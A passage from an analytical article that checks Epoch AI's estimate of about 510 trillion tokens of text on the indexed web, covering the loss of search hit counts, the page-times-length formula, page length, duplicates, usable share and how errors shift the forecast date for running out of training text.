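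Google began requiring JavaScript for all searches on the same day, according to TechRadar's *Surviving Google's JavaScript rendering shift* (2025). Programs that download a page without running its scripts stopped receiving results. Practical Ecommerce's *Google's JavaScript SERPs Impact Trackers, AI* reports that Google wanted to protect its services from bots and abuse. The website's notice says only that Google makes automatic retrieval very difficult, but the new requirement is the likely cause.

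Someone could still look up 28 words by hand if Google displayed the counts. In May 2024 Google moved them into a menu labelled "Tools", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Number Of Search Results Dropped Google Search Results Page (Hidden Under Tools)* (2024), and later that year it tested removing them altogether. The technology writer Kazim Ali Alvi reports that Bing has stopped displaying its counts too.

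The programming interfaces are closing as well. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025 and directs customers to a service that supplies web results to AI agents. Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page says that the interface Epoch used no longer accepts new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. Until then, an existing customer whose search engine covers the entire web could repeat Epoch's study in a day, since Epoch used 100 words and Google allows 100 free searches a day. After that, searching the whole index by program will require a separate service. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* invites customers to register their interest in that service but doesn't mention whether it will report hit counts.

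## From page counts to token counts

Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of 250 billion indexed pages by the average amount of text on a page to get about 510 trillion tokens. The page count is by far the least certain part of this calculation. Other estimates of Google's index would give between 7 trillion and 700 trillion tokens. The amount of text per page is also uncertain, because cleaned-up web pages hold only about a third as much as Epoch assumed. But training datasets have grown so fast that doubling the total number of tokens would delay the date developers run out of text by only about ten months.

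### Epoch's formula

For a given year, the formula is:

tokens = pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues used 7,000 bytes per page, with a 95% interval from 6,100 to 8,200, and one token for every 4 bytes, with an interval from 2 to 5. The average page then has 1,750 tokens, or about 1,400 English words, and 250 billion pages have 438 trillion tokens. To project the total to other years, they applied growth of 0% to 10% a year.

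The published median is 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median is the middle result of a simulation that draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times.

Simulating the inputs doesn't by itself explain the extra 72 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave the inputs log-normal distributions, which are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If such inputs are independent, the median of their product equals the product of their medians. So either the growth term raised the estimate, or at least one input's median in the simulation differed from the one in the text.

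The page count is the most likely source of the difference. The paper also gives a total for Common Crawl, 130 trillion tokens from 75 billion unique addresses, and 75 billion times 1,750 is 131 trillion, so the other two inputs, bytes per page and bytes per token, seem to have kept their stated values. At 1,750 tokens a page, 510 trillion tokens would need about 291 billion pages, between the median of Epoch's page estimates (250 billion) and their mean (330 billion). With 250 billion pages, the midpoints of the other two intervals, 7,150 bytes per page and 3.5 bytes per token, would also give 511 trillion tokens, but they would put Common Crawl at 153 trillion. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

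This difference is small compared with the width of the interval, which comes mostly from uncertainty in the page count. The highest plausible page count is 12 times the lowest, compared with 2.5 times for bytes per token and 1.3 times for bytes per page.

### What other page counts would give

The same 1,750 tokens per page can be applied to the other numbers that people quote for the size of the web:

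| Pages or addresses | What the number is | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3.98 billion | Last daily estimate from hit counts, 2025 | 7 trillion |
| 49.4 billion | Highest daily estimate from hit counts, 2011 | 86 trillion |
| 75 billion | Unique addresses in Common Crawl, 2024 | 131 trillion |
| 250 billion | Epoch's median for Google's index, 2024 | 438 trillion |
| 400 billion | Documents in Google's index in 2020, according to a lawyer's question | 700 trillion |
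| 130 trillion | URLs known to Google, 2016 | About 230,000 trillion |

The lowest figure is hard to believe. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, twice as many as the whole index would hold by that estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because training datasets include pages that have since disappeared from the web. But Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl alone had more than half as many pages as such an index would.

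The highest figure is meaningless as an amount of text, because it counts addresses and not stored pages.

Common Crawl's total is also easy to misread because it includes repeat downloads. Villalobos and colleagues give it as over 250 billion pages, the same number as their estimate for Google's index, but Common Crawl has only 75 billion unique addresses, so most of those pages must be repeats. Counting the repeats may be why Epoch AI says on its page about dataset sizes that Common Crawl contains "hundreds of trillions of words", when its 130 trillion tokens are only about 104 trillion words.

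Epoch estimates that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion tokens, a figure derived from yearly uploads rather than from a page count. Villalobos and colleagues started with an estimated 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens uploaded in 2024 and scaled this to the number of internet users in each earlier year, assuming that the average user has always written the same amount. Because the total includes closed platforms and private messages, it is only an upper limit for the indexed web.

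It is also a rough limit. To estimate how much text closed platforms hold, Villalobos and colleagues divided the amount of text on each of four social networks by that network's share of web traffic. This gave a total of 3,000 trillion tokens based on Facebook and 140 trillion based on Reddit, and they took the geometric mean of all four totals, 760 trillion. In their estimate for private messages, they mistakenly converted an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, which would raise the estimate from 165 trillion tokens a year to about 260 trillion.

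### How much text is on a page

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that Common Crawl's pages are typical of the indexed web, because Common Crawl aims for a representative sample and collects pages much as search engines do. Even if they are right, the figure of 7,000 bytes per page is probably out of date. The average page in Common Crawl grew from about 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and 7,000 is roughly the middle of that range. If pages kept growing by 2% to 4% a year, they averaged about 8,700 to 9,200 bytes by 2024, which would raise the token total by a quarter to a third.

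The choice of which text to count affects the estimate more. A page's plain text includes menus, cookie notices and lists of links, which developers usually remove before training. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues measured 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, the cleaned dataset they used for their word frequencies, and found an average of only 621 to 653 tokens per page, depending on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). At 640 tokens a page, 250 billion pages would hold 160 trillion tokens.

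More recent datasets have pages of similar length. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) quotes the team behind FinePDFs, a 2025 dataset of PDF files, who found that their median document had about 5,300 characters, twice the median in other web datasets. That median would then be around 600 tokens.

The short pages in RefinedWeb also affect the page count. Epoch's method overestimates the number of pages if those in the index are longer than those in the sample, as happened when the earlier team tested it on New York Times articles. If Google's pages average 1,750 tokens, a rare word would appear on nearly three times as large a share of them as of RefinedWeb's pages, and the estimated page count would be nearly three times too high. Multiplying that inflated count by RefinedWeb's 640 tokens per page gives roughly the right total, 160 trillion, whatever the true length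 of Google's pages, whereas multiplying it by 1,750 would count the extra length twice.

This correction is smaller for common words, because most pages already contain them. It is only approximate for rare words, because menus use different words from articles. Still, the 510 trillion figure is probably too high, because it combines a page count based on short, cleaned pages with a page length based on long, uncleaned ones.

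Averages also depend heavily on a few very long documents. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset built from 26 crawls of German academic websites. Among its ordinary web pages, those with at least 131,072 tokens, the length of a book, hold about a quarter of the text. The 2008 textbook says search engines generally index only the first few thousand words of a page. If Google does this, much of the text on the long pages it indexes is missing from its index, though a developer could still collect it by crawling those pages.

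Text is spread even more unevenly across PDFs. Foppiano, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that 3% of those with any text held half of all the text. At the time, Common Crawl cut off every file at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes). This affected 23% of the PDFs, which held 63% of the text, and software could recover very little from the damaged files. In March 2025 Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 mebibytes, which would still have cut off PDFs holding 30% of the text.

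The missing PDF text probably doesn't change Epoch's total much. PDFs averaged about 4,100 words (some 5,100 tokens) in Foppiano's data, but they made up only 0.8% of the files in an early 2023 crawl. Even if Epoch's average left out all PDF text, including it would add about 40 tokens to the average page. The effect would be larger if PDFs make up a much bigger share of Google's index than of Common Crawl.

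### Duplicates and other languages

Epoch's formula treats the text on every page as new. Google removes many copies from its index, but nobody outside the company knows how many remain or whether its hit counts include them.

Training datasets show how much repetition there can be. FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token dataset of English text filtered from Common Crawl. According to the blog Educating Silicon, removing every duplicate would shrink it by about 75%, to 3 or 4 trillion tokens. The same reduction would bring 510 trillion tokens down to about 130 trillion. However, FineWeb combines crawls since 2013, so many of its duplicates must be the same page fetched again. A single crawl is a better comparison for an index. Within each crawl in *RefinedGAW*, 31% of the distinct texts from ordinary web pages appeared more than once.

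Other languages probably raise the total. Google's index may have more non-English pages than Epoch's estimate allows for, and their text can also take more tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer averages 4.41 characters per token on RefinedWeb but only 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry.

It is unclear how much of this text is on the open web. China has more internet users than any other country, yet *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content. Much Chinese writing may be in apps that crawlers can't reach.

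### From raw to effective stock

The raw stock of 510 trillion tokens includes spam and other text of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock by removing low-quality text and then accounting for training on the rest several times.

The paper puts the usable share at 10% to 40%. The lower end matches an experiment in which researchers filtered Common Crawl text down to 20% of its original size and got the best model by discarding half of what remained, leaving 10%. The upper end is harder to trace, because the paper says the filtering step for RefinedWeb removed about 30% of the data, which would leave 70%.

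If 10% to 40% of its text is usable, the indexed web has 51 to 204 trillion tokens of usable text. The 160 trillion tokens calculated from cleaned-up pages fall within this range. Correcting the page length would therefore lower the raw stock by more than the effective stock, because developers would filter out most of the removed text anyway.

Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and Rush (2025) trained 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as new data. The benefit of additional passes eventually falls to zero. An earlier version of this research estimated that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5 because a factor of 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

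The two adjustments roughly cancel out. The geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%, and the geometric mean of 3 and 5 is about 3.9, so the effective stock is about 0.77 times the raw stock, or 395 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 300 trillion in their summary, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and about 400 trillion for 2028 in the paper. Growth between 2024 and 2028 could account for much of the difference.

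### How the total affects the forecast date

In 2024 the largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Epoch's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

If the true stock is *k* times Epoch's estimate, the date moves by

log₁₀(*k*) ÷ 0.38 years

Doubling the stock therefore adds 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months. The stock would last about six months longer if there were 400 billion pages instead of 250 billion, and would run out nearly two years sooner if there were 49.4 billion.

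Estimating from computing power gives a similar answer. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 training tokens for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the total is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. Training on 400 trillion tokens would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, which also finds that training computation grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the remaining hundredfold increase would take just under three years, until about mid-2028. Doubling the stock would require four times as much computation, which would again add about ten months.

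How developers train their models can affect when the text runs out more than the size of the web does. Many "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, but only until 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. An error in the estimated stock would have to be fourteenfold to move the date from 2028 to 2025.

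The growth rate seems to have held for at least a year after Llama 3. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for that model in April 2024 and 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. But this compares only two models, from different companies. The list ends in August 2025 and has no figures for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. It gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller version released the same day, so the larger number may not be a count of distinct text.

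On the same page, Epoch AI also gives a faster trend of 3.7 times a year. That trend covers models back to 2010 and mixes units, with GPT-4's dataset measured in words and Llama 3's in tokens. If that rate were right, doubling the stock would add only about six months.

### Other estimates of usable text

In Epoch's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They based the high-quality stock on books, scientific papers and code, so the size of the indexed web hardly affected that forecast. They estimated that the indexed web held 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words by multiplying tens of billions of pages by 500 to 50,000 words each. The 2024 estimate falls well within that range.

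The stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's dataset passed that in April 2024, roughly when predicted. But developers did not run out of text, because they had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to match or beat curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that this finding increased their estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and that repeating data added another factor of 2 to 5.

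Educating Silicon estimated the high-quality text on the web at 60 trillion to 160 trillion tokens. The blog started from FineWeb's 15 trillion English tokens and added 18 trillion for the other languages in Common Crawl. It then added a larger allowance for pages that Common Crawl missed, based on what its author called "extremely crude reasoning". The result is close to Epoch's estimate of 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens before repetition, but both estimates rely on Common Crawl, so they could share its biases.

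News reports that only repeat Epoch's forecast are not additional evidence. Fortune (2024), for example, reported that public text would run out in two to eight years, which is Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032.

A token count is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets from different years. They found that improvements in datasets from 2019 to 2025 helped as much as a twelvefold increase in computing power, while improvements in the models helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The experiments were small and used fairly easy tests. But if the same holds for large models, better selection of text could let developers keep improving their models even if the supply of new text stopped growing.
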